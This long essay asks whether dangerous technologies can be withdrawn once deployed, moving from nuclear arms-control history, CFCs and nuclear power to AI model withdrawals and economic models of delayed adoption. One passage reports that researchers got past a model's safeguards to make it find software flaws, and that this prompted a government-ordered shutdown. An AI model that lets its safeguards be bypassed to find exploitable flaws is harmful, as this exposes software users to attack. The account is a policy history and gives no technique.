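The Franck Report recommended that the government demonstrate the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island before deciding whether to use it against Japan. It argued that nobody would trust a country that secretly built such a weapon, dropped it on a city without warning and then proposed a ban. If an agreement looked unlikely, the report favored keeping the bomb secret for longer, since a later start to the arms race would leave the United States further ahead.

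Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Four leading physicists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war. Officials also feared that the bomb might fail in a demonstration. On 21 June the committee that advised President Truman on the bomb reaffirmed that the United States should use it.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had helped to start the American programme by drafting the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. In July 1945 he wrote a petition whose first draft asked President Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in that phase of the war, as Mitchell recounts in *The First Nuclear Protest*. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked only that Truman not use the bomb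 unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them, and that he weigh the moral responsibility even then.

Sixty-nine colleagues signed Leo Szilard's petition with him. It went through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held it for about a week. Neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

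Szilard's petition might have failed even if Truman had read it. By then the government had spent about $2 billion on the bomb and was preparing to invade Japan. The petitioners wanted it to give up an immediate military advantage. They could not take their case to voters or Congress because the project was secret. Their colleagues were also divided. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that July, only 13% opposed any military use of the bomb in that war, while 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender.

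The scientists were right about the monopoly. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, and it took four.

### The control plans of 1946

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly used its first resolution to create a commission on eliminating atomic weapons. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, led the American preparations. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, published that March, drew heavily on Oppenheimer's ideas.

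The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 started from the fact that the same mines and plants could supply fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Inspectors visiting a national uranium plant would therefore have to work out what its owners intended. To avoid this, the report proposed an international authority that would own all uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Any government that opened its own uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose, and inspectors would only have to find the mine.

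The authority would also spread its plants across many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would know at once and could respond before it had bombs. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Oppenheimer directed the bomb's design, notes that this system relied on openness rather than immediate punishment, so it could work only if the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated.

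Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. On 14 June he told the UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recalls in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months.

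The two sides disagreed on three main points:

| Issue | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | An international authority runs dangerous plants and searches freely for secret ones | Governments enforce the ban themselves; from 1947, inspectors may also make periodic visits to declared plants |
| Veto | No country can veto the punishment of a violator | The great powers keep their veto in the Security Council |
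| Who disarms first | The United States destroys its bombs once controls are working | The United States destroys its bombs before controls are in place |

The order of steps mattered so much because only the United States had bombs, about nine at the end of 1946. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb programme while the Americans were still armed, and the Americans could then have found a reason never to disarm. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs with no way of checking whether Soviet scientists were building some.

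The UN commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Talks continued without success until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on LessWrong, describes this test as effectively ending the chance to create a central authority. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers than the authority the plan had proposed.

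There may never have been a chance to agree on international control of nuclear weapons. Stalin ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, and his spies had already sent him details of the American design. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, concluded that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had been more open with him.

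American support for international control also had limits. Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure others could not arm against it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the negotiations and surrounding debates from 1944 to 1951. They found that even radical plans can win wide support when a new technology is frightening enough and international politics is in upheaval, but that this support may be weak or cynical. A government can back a plan partly because it expects its rival to reject the plan and take the blame.

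Zaidi and Dafoe also describe policymaking in these years as more muddling through than careful strategy, and they think secrecy may have done harm. Their study is good evidence that control is hard to agree on during a rivalry. But it covers one negotiation between two governments that distrusted each other for many other reasons, so it cannot show that such agreements always fail.

### Weapons that governments gave up

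The arms race that followed produced far more weapons than anyone had in 1946, and governments later got rid of most of them. *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a page that Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) keep up to date, estimates that there were about 70,300 warheads at the peak in 1986 and 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83%.

Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, when the Cold War had ended and both sides had many weapons they no longer thought they needed. Treaties helped. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and in 1991 to make large cuts in long-range weapons. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through announcements rather than a negotiated treaty.

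Some of these cuts would be hard to reverse. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel to American power stations. Replacing that bomb material would require enriching uranium again. But the United States still stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads at a plant in Texas, according to Kristensen and colleagues. It could reuse some of them much faster than it could make new ones.

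South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given all of them up. Its apartheid government secretly built six bombs and had started a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme to end. Engineers had taken the bombs apart by 1991. De Klerk told the public in 1993, and international inspectors then checked the records and the sites. When he gave the order, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and South Africa wanted to escape its isolation. Some historians add that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successors.

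Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the nuclear weapons they inherited when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads on its territory, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus about 80. By the end of 1996, all these warheads were in Russia. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect the three countries' borders, and Ukraine also received fuel for its nuclear power stations.

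These cases are weaker evidence for disarmament than the number of warheads suggests, because Moscow had kept the codes needed to launch the missiles. Ukraine's engineers might eventually have taken control of some weapons, but the country was short of money and would have faced pressure from Russia and the United States. Russia broke its promise when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Governments considering disarmament now know how little the assurances protected Ukraine. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that Russia is also preparing to place nuclear weapons in Belarus again.

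### How treaties limited spread and testing

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The main treaty against their spread, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, took effect in 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. Its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let inspectors check that they do not divert civilian nuclear material to bombs. In return they can obtain nuclear technology for peaceful uses, and the five powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

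Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a bomb three years later. It is hard to know how much of the restraint elsewhere is due to the treaty. Sweden gave up its plans before the treaty took effect, while South Korea and Taiwan stopped their weapons programmes largely because the United States, which they relied on for protection, pressed them to. But the treaty's inspections make it harder to cheat, so a government that forgoes the bomb has less reason to fear that its neighbour is secretly building one.

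Governments also restricted testing. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards, but both eventually stopped. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has never taken legal effect because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Even so, North Korea is the only country that has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that American officials now accuse China of having resumed testing, and that the two governments have met quietly this year to discuss the accusation.

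### After New START

The five powers have not kept their side of the bargain in full. All nine nuclear-armed countries are modernising their arsenals. Kristensen and Korda estimate that military stockpiles, which exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, rose by about 130 warheads during 2025 to 9,745. Part of the increase comes from their revised estimate for Russia. The world total still fell, but only because the United States and Russia continued to dismantle retired warheads.

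The last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), it limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and allowed each side to inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

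When the treaty ended, Russia said it would stay within the main limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. The United States did not take up the offer and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August.

Without a treaty, both countries could deploy more weapons without building new warheads. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads and another 1,930 in reserve, some of which it could load onto existing missiles and bombers. They count about 1,800 deployed warheads in Russia. Both deployed totals are above the treaty's limit of 1,550, but neither country necessarily broke the treaty, because it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

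Smaller arsenals are growing too. China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, 20 more than a year earlier. Britain has raised its stockpile limit from 225 to 260 warheads. France announced in March 2026 that it would add an undisclosed number of warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*.

On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Their joint statement, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The three countries also agreed to talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they did not agree on any limits or set a date.

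Trump said that morning that limits are difficult because when he asks China to stop building weapons, it asks whether he would cut 2,000 American ones. Such a cut would leave the United States with about 3,000, nearly five times as many as China. Trump said a country needs only about ten, but he called deep cuts "a hard thing". Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that he added at the summit that "once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them".

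### Whether anyone could uninvent the bomb

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed the common view that complete nuclear disarmament could never last because nobody can uninvent the bomb. Their argument depends on the difference between explicit knowledge, which people can write down, and tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice and from each other, as a baker learns to tell when dough is ready.

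In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi used interviews with weapons designers and the history of nuclear programmes to argue that building a bomb requires a great deal of tacit knowledge. If all designers stopped work and trained no successors, this knowledge would die with them. Later designers would have to reinvent much of it, so nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense".

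The Manhattan Project supports the view that written information is not enough to build a bomb. Oppenheimer first thought that about 50 scientists and 50 technicians could design one, because the theory looked nearly complete. By the end of 1945, the staff of Los Alamos and their families numbered about 8,200. British scientists had worked there, but Britain still needed more than five years to get from its decision to build a bomb, in January 1947, to its first test, in October 1952. If written information were enough, Britain should have been faster than the Americans, who took about three years. Shortages of money and bomb material also slowed the British, so missing skills can explain only part of the delay.

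A later American failure is clearer evidence. In the 1980s the United States made a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, and then closed the plant. When it needed more in the 2000s, most of the people who had made Fogbank were gone and had left few records. The first new batches did not work properly. Engineers eventually found that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential, which the first makers had not known. The programme lost at least a year and tens of millions of dollars.

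But the engineers eventually succeeded, and a government that urgently wanted a bomb would probably spend whatever it took. It would also start out knowing that a bomb was possible, an advantage the Manhattan Project lacked.

In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design to design an atomic bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in under three years. The project, called the Nth Country Experiment, is described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. It is strong evidence that a few good physicists can relearn the basic principles, but much weaker evidence that these three could have built the weapon, because they worked on paper and Livermore's experts told them how their proposed experiments would have turned out.

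A crude bomb may also require little of the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another. The Americans used this design without testing it first, and South Africa chose the same type. The hardest part is obtaining the enriched uranium, and countries with civilian enrichment plants would keep that ability after disarming. The skills needed for compact modern warheads would probably disappear sooner.

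Jonathan Schell, whose influential books argued for abolishing nuclear weapons, accepted that nobody could erase the knowledge of how to build them, but he thought disarmed countries could deter each other through their ability to rearm. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes an analyst named Ford, who replies that relearning weapons design after a long break can be terribly hard. If Ford is right, a country could not rely on rearming in time. A country that relearned faster than its rivals might also gain a brief monopoly, so each country would have a reason to keep its designers in practice.

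Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. He thinks countries can make disarmament harder to reverse by taking apart the whole system behind the weapons, including its materials, skills and institutions, and by changing what people think the weapons are for. By this standard, a country that scraps its missiles but keeps its bomb material and design laboratories has taken only some of these steps. Even if the loss of skills could not prevent a country from rearming, it could give other countries several years' warning of an attempt.

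MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies only after designers have stopped work, and governments have rarely been willing to stop them. Nine of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons still have them. The exception, South Africa, gave them up when its enemies no longer seemed dangerous and none of its neighbours had the bomb. No government that faced a nuclear-armed rival has given up all the nuclear weapons it was able to fire.

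The claim that nobody managed to take nuclear weapons back is therefore true of the countries that rely on them most. But governments have destroyed more than four-fifths of the weapons that existed in 1986 and kept the number of nuclear-armed countries far below Kennedy's forecast, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The nine remaining arsenals are deeply entrenched, though eighty-one years is too short to show that they are permanent.

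## Whether AI could be withdrawn once deployed

The argument for waiting assumes that later generations could not undo an early mistake with AI. How hard that would be depends on whether they needed to switch off one model, keep every model of a certain kind out of use, or reverse the changes people had made because AI was available. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change practically irreversible if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. Its examples include how nuclear weapons changed conflicts between great powers.

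### How AI differs from the bomb

AI is easier to withdraw than nuclear weapons in some ways and harder in others.

Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, which are slow and expensive to produce. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Governments could therefore cut off new chips more easily than uranium, which many countries mine. Chips also wear out or become outdated within years, while enriched uranium lasts. But the number of chips needed for a given ability keeps falling, whereas a bomb will always need kilograms of its material. If that number fell by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 in five years. Dependence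 on chips makes it easier for governments to hold back the next frontier model, but it won't prevent people from reproducing an existing ability for long.

A trained model is a file. If it has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, it fits on an ordinary hard drive, and anyone who has the file can copy it, which nobody can do with a warhead. A model with open weights is therefore harder to withdraw than any bomb. A model that stays on its maker's servers is much easier to withdraw, because the company can cut off every user in minutes, whereas South Africa's engineers needed about a year to take apart six nuclear bombs.

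Private ownership makes AI easier to withdraw than nuclear weapons. No court can take nuclear weapons from the governments that own them, while a legislature can ban the products of the companies that own most advanced AI. Those companies can lobby against a ban, but they can't threaten force to stop the police from enforcing it. AI will become harder to withdraw if armies come to depend on it, because a government that fears a rival's AI may guard its own as closely as its nuclear weapons.

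Forbidden AI work would be harder to detect than a forbidden bomb programme. Enrichment leaves traces of uranium, and instruments around the world pick up nuclear tests. A large data centre is easy to spot from its size and electricity use, but the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a harmless one. The planners of 1946 faced the same problem with uranium plants. A small model is even harder to find because it can run on a few machines in an office.

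AI is also harder to withdraw because people use it every day. Bush and Gorbachev could withdraw thousands of warheads in 1991 without disrupting most people's daily lives, but hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots to study, write and program, and many would object to losing them.

These differences suggest that a government could stop a company from offering a closed model far more easily than it could give up its nuclear weapons, but might never get rid of a model whose weights have been published. The history of AI models since 2023 fits both predictions.

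### Models that companies and governments tried to withdraw

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who wanted it back organised under the hashtag #Keep4o. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* reports that some had built their work around the model and others treated it as a confidant or romantic partner. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours.

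OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that it had made its newer models warmer and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still mean several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users objected again, partly because they found the newer model cold. The *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". Users' resistance had delayed the withdrawal by six months but did not prevent it, and most users had moved to a replacement by the time it happened.

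The American government forced a much faster withdrawal in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software flaws. On 12 June it imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script send Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The script got a reply shortly before seven that evening, California time, and an error a minute later.

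The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The shutdown is strong evidence that a government can have a closed model switched off worldwide within hours. But Fable 5 was only three days old and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so the case is weak evidence about whether a government could withdraw a model that hospitals and banks have relied on for ten years.

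The suspension may also have done little to reduce the danger. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, anyone who wanted this ability could have switched to another model that evening.

Kimi's maker has published the weights of many of its models, and no government can recall them. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating. Most people abandon an old open model when a better one appears, but someone who wants to use it for harm can keep it for as long as they have a computer that can run it.

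The European Union has a more regular procedure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can ask a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and it can fine a company that refuses up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that wants European customers has good reason to comply. But the power covers only the EU market, and people can get around a regional ban. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after a dispute with the country's data protection authority, and some Italians kept using it through software that hid their location.

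### How governments got rid of ozone-destroying gases

Governments have withdrawn at least one useful technology, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), from almost the whole world. For decades, manufacturers put these gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, counts this among the hardest kinds of problem to manage, because nobody understood the harm until the products were in wide use.

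Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. Every country has since joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of ozone-destroying substances. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

The treaty succeeded for several reasons. A small number of companies made most of the gases, and they could earn money from substitutes. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, which made staying out costly. Rich countries paid poor ones to switch. Governments could also tighten the schedule as evidence improved, without negotiating a new treaty each time. When some substitutes proved to be powerful greenhouse gases, governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

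Scientists could also detect cheating by sampling the air, a method that would not reveal a secret AI model. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned gas were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell again.

Frontier AI also comes from a small number of companies, and governments could restrict trade in chips as they restricted trade in CFCs. But while a refrigerator with a different gas keeps food just as cold, a safer, weaker AI model will not do the same work as one that is dangerous because it is so capable. The ozone treaty is therefore a better precedent for replacing a model that has bad values with an equally capable one than for giving up a level of capability.

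### Nuclear power and the cost of going without

Withdrawing a technology can also kill people if its replacement is worse. Accelerationists make this argument about nuclear power. They think fear held it back and people burned coal instead. In his 2023 manifesto, Andreessen called the failure to deploy it widely "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". On this view, critics of AI would repeat the mistake by comparing it with nuclear weapons rather than nuclear power.

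The best-known estimate of the lives at stake comes from the climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), they calculated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. Their upper estimate was over 7.5 million, according to *Life-saving case for nuclear* by World Nuclear News, an industry source. Discover's *Nuclear Power Has Saved Millions of Lives, Report Says* (2013) reports that they attributed about 4,900 deaths to nuclear power itself.

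The calculation assumes that without reactors, coal would have supplied 95% of the missing electricity and gas the other 5%. The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool and his colleagues objected that saving energy and building renewables would cut emissions more effectively in the near term. They also accused Kharecha and Hansen of choosing the worst figures for deaths from coal. In a published reply, Kharecha and Hansen denied this and said they had given average values with their ranges. The objection about renewables is stronger for decisions made now than for those made in the 1970s, when solar panels were far too expensive to replace a power station.

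Their estimate covers only reactors that operated, so it does not count deaths that occurred because others were never built. If twice as much nuclear power had replaced coal, the same method would suggest roughly another 1.8 million lives saved. More direct evidence comes from Germany, which closed several reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost power and that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

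*Social Control of Technological Risks* cites estimates that pollution from American coal plants killed about 13,200 people in 2010, and that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster will eventually have killed about 4,000. On these estimates, replacing all the country's coal plants with Chernobyl-style reactors might have reduced deaths even if there had been three such disasters a year.

But fear was only one reason for the slowdown. Reactors became very expensive to build, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than power companies had expected. The economist Quiggin (2023), replying to Andreessen, pointed out that new reactors have barely kept pace with closures while solar power has boomed. The world was then adding about 400 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, nearly the total capacity of all its reactors, although a gigawatt of panels generates much less electricity over a year. This growth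 came too late to prevent the deaths coal had already caused.

A more serious objection to the nuclear comparison is that a failed reactor does limited damage. Astral Codex Ten's *Kelly Bets On Civilization* describes a world that tries ten technologies, each with an even chance of going badly. If they are like nuclear power, some people die in accidents and everyone else lives in abundance. If they are like AI, everyone dies unless all ten go well, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The objection depends on AI's failures being that severe. Nuclear power remains a fair comparison for lesser failures, such as a tutor that gives bad lessons or a chatbot that flatters its users.

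The German closures also weaken the claim that societies can't give up a technology once they depend on it. Nuclear power supplied more than a fifth of Germany's electricity in 2010, and the last German reactor shut down in 2023. Germany could do this because it had other ways of producing electricity. But if a hospital let AI read every X-ray for thirty years and trained no radiologists, it could not switch the AI off without leaving patients undiagnosed.

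### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Nobody knows what harm a new technology will do, so "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (Collingridge, quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time people know, so much depends on the technology that change is slow and expensive.

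Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the effects of leaded petrol. Today everyone knows about these problems, but roads, suburbs and jobs have grown up around the car.

Collingridge thought that instead of trying to predict a technology's effects, people should make decisions that let them discover mistakes quickly and fix them cheaply. A school that buys an AI tutor might follow this advice by keeping its textbooks and training its teachers to work without AI. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock similarly advise governments to keep as many options as possible for regulating AI before it transforms society.

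Croy replies that keeping options open costs money, and that someone who can predict nothing can't know how much to spend on it. He adds that it can be reasonable to accept less flexibility when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. Accelerationists can make the same argument about poverty and disease.

The dilemma can sometimes be overcome. Governments eventually removed lead from petrol and made exhaust fumes much cleaner, though they acted late. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that people have managed risks well when they understood how the harm came about, even with new technologies. It places AI among the harder cases because the term covers so many different activities that a rule can easily miss the dangerous ones.

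People made cars cleaner without giving them up. Similarly, people who dislike an AI model's values can often retrain or replace the model without giving up AI. Bad values are therefore easier to correct than the argument for waiting suggests, provided that someone who wants the change still has the power to order it.

### When it pays to wait

A small example shows why it matters whether a decision can be undone. Suppose deploying an AI system now would gain one unit of benefit this year and one in each of the next 50 years, but there is a 5% chance that the system is harmful, in which case each of those later years loses one unit instead. One unit could stand for a hundred thousand lives. The table ignores discounting.

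| Choice | This year | Later years if harmless (95%) | Later years if harmful (5%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 1 | 50 | −50 | 46 |
| Wait a year and learn the truth | 0 | 50 | 0 | 47.5 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0 | 50 | −50 | 45 |
| Deploy now and withdraw if harmful | 1 | 50 | 0 | 48.5 |

If people can't undo the deployment but a year of study would reveal the truth, they should wait, because waiting loses 1 but avoids an expected loss of 2.5. If they can learn the truth only by deploying the system, they would learn nothing by waiting a year, and deploying now is better, 46 to 45.

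If the system can be withdrawn after a year, deploying now is worth 48.5, more than waiting could ever be worth. When waiting would reveal the truth, deploying now is still better if the chance of a successful withdrawal is above 60%. That chance is probably higher than 60% for a new closed model and close to zero for one with published weights. So at the same odds of harm, releasing a model through a company's website can be justified even if publishing its weights is not.

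Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, uses a similar two-period model to criticise calls for delay. He argues that regulators may discover some harms only when people use AI in the real world. If adoption is reversible, even a pessimist may then want to adopt quickly. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that it also does damage of 2 if it is harmful, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Someone who could learn nothing would reject AI if the chance of harm was above 50%. Someone who could learn by using it and then stop should try it at any chance up to about 66%. (This figure follows from his payoffs. The formula printed in his draft has a sign error and gives a higher one.)

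We can learn from use by giving the system to only some people at first. In the table's example, suppose that the chance of noticing harm in the first year equals the share of people who have the system, and that those who have it can't give it up. The best first step is then to give it to 70% of people, which is worth 46.2. If a trial with 10% of people were certain to reveal any harm, it would be worth 47.35, almost as much as learning the truth without deploying the system at all. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend testing risky systems this way before the regulator either releases or withdraws them.

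A regulator may also know less than the company and suspect that the company cares too little about harm to others. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies this case for a technology that nobody can scale back, when people learn both by using it and by waiting. It proposes an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period, which the regulator changes as evidence arrives. It proves that no other rule guarantees a better worst-case outcome. If the company goes slower than the cap, it does so because it has reason to expect bad news, and its caution also protects everyone else. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon the rule later. These results assume that the regulator can enforce the cap, which would be difficult for AI that people run on their own computers.

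### Why a more powerful technology can call for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows that if a technology might do great and irreversible damage, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it later rather than sooner.

In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster happens if the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, and some of the sectors that have switched then can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's power. For example, an AI that writes better propaganda does more harm. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that there won't be one.

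In a simplified case, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × N / (ρ − g_N)]

*N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and *g_N* and *g_O* are their growth rates. The discount rate is *ρ*, and *δ* is the damage per unit of new output after a disaster. The chance that the technology is dangerous is *μ*, the yearly rate of disaster if it is dangerous is *λ*, and the chance that the sector can't switch back is *η*. The left side is the gain from switching this year. The right side is the yearly risk that a disaster happens and the sector can't switch back, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

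The last term explains the surprising result. A yearly loss that starts at 1 and grows at the rate *g_N* has a present value of 1 / (*ρ* − *g_N*). With a discount rate of 4%, this is about 71 if the technology improves by 2.6% a year and 500 if it improves by 3.8%. Being trapped is therefore about seven times as bad with the faster technology. Faster growth also means that a delay loses a smaller share of the total value, because more of the benefit lies in the distant future. Giving up the first year's output loses about 1.4% of the total in the slower case and 0.2% in the faster one.

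Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, an average of 20 years before the disaster if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back. After a disaster, damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The best policy reaches full adoption in about 40 years with the slower technology and almost 60 with the faster one. By their formula, the faster technology should come into use earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18, because it soon becomes much better than the old one. But after 30 years it should be in about 14% of sectors, compared with 29% for the slower technology.

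The result reverses if the damage is small enough that the new technology would still produce more than it destroys after a disaster. Faster improvement is then a reason to adopt it sooner. The model therefore supports caution in sectors where a failure would be severe, such as power grids, and quick adoption where it would be mild. Companies won't necessarily follow this order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI that spreads disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media company. They suggest that governments could keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until people know more about the risk, while allowing it in others.

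Gans's criticism applies to this model, since Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not they use the technology. They acknowledge that people could learn more from early use, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. The model works only if the discount rate is higher than the technology's growth rate, so it can't be applied to an economy growing at 18% a year unless people care very little about the future.

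For the argument about poverty, the more important limitation is that the model adds up output without accounting for who receives it or when they die. Future output is so large that a short delay reduces the total only slightly, even though a child who dies of malaria during the delay receives none of it.

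## What a delay would buy and what it could cost

A delay could lead to deaths, so it needs to bring benefits that justify it. People who want to wait hope that later generations would choose better values for AI and that researchers would make AI systems safer. The evidence on values comes mainly from two centuries of moral change, while much of the evidence on safety comes from short pauses that AI companies took in 2026.

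### Whether values improve with time

Most people today approve of how values have changed since 1800, at least on slavery and women's rights, but the changes were slow. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, and Mauritania, the last country to abolish slavery, did so in 1981. New Zealand let women vote in national elections in 1893, and Switzerland did in 1971. Saudi women first voted, in local elections, in 2015. Abolition is still incomplete in practice, and the International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 50 million people were in forced labour or forced marriages in 2021.

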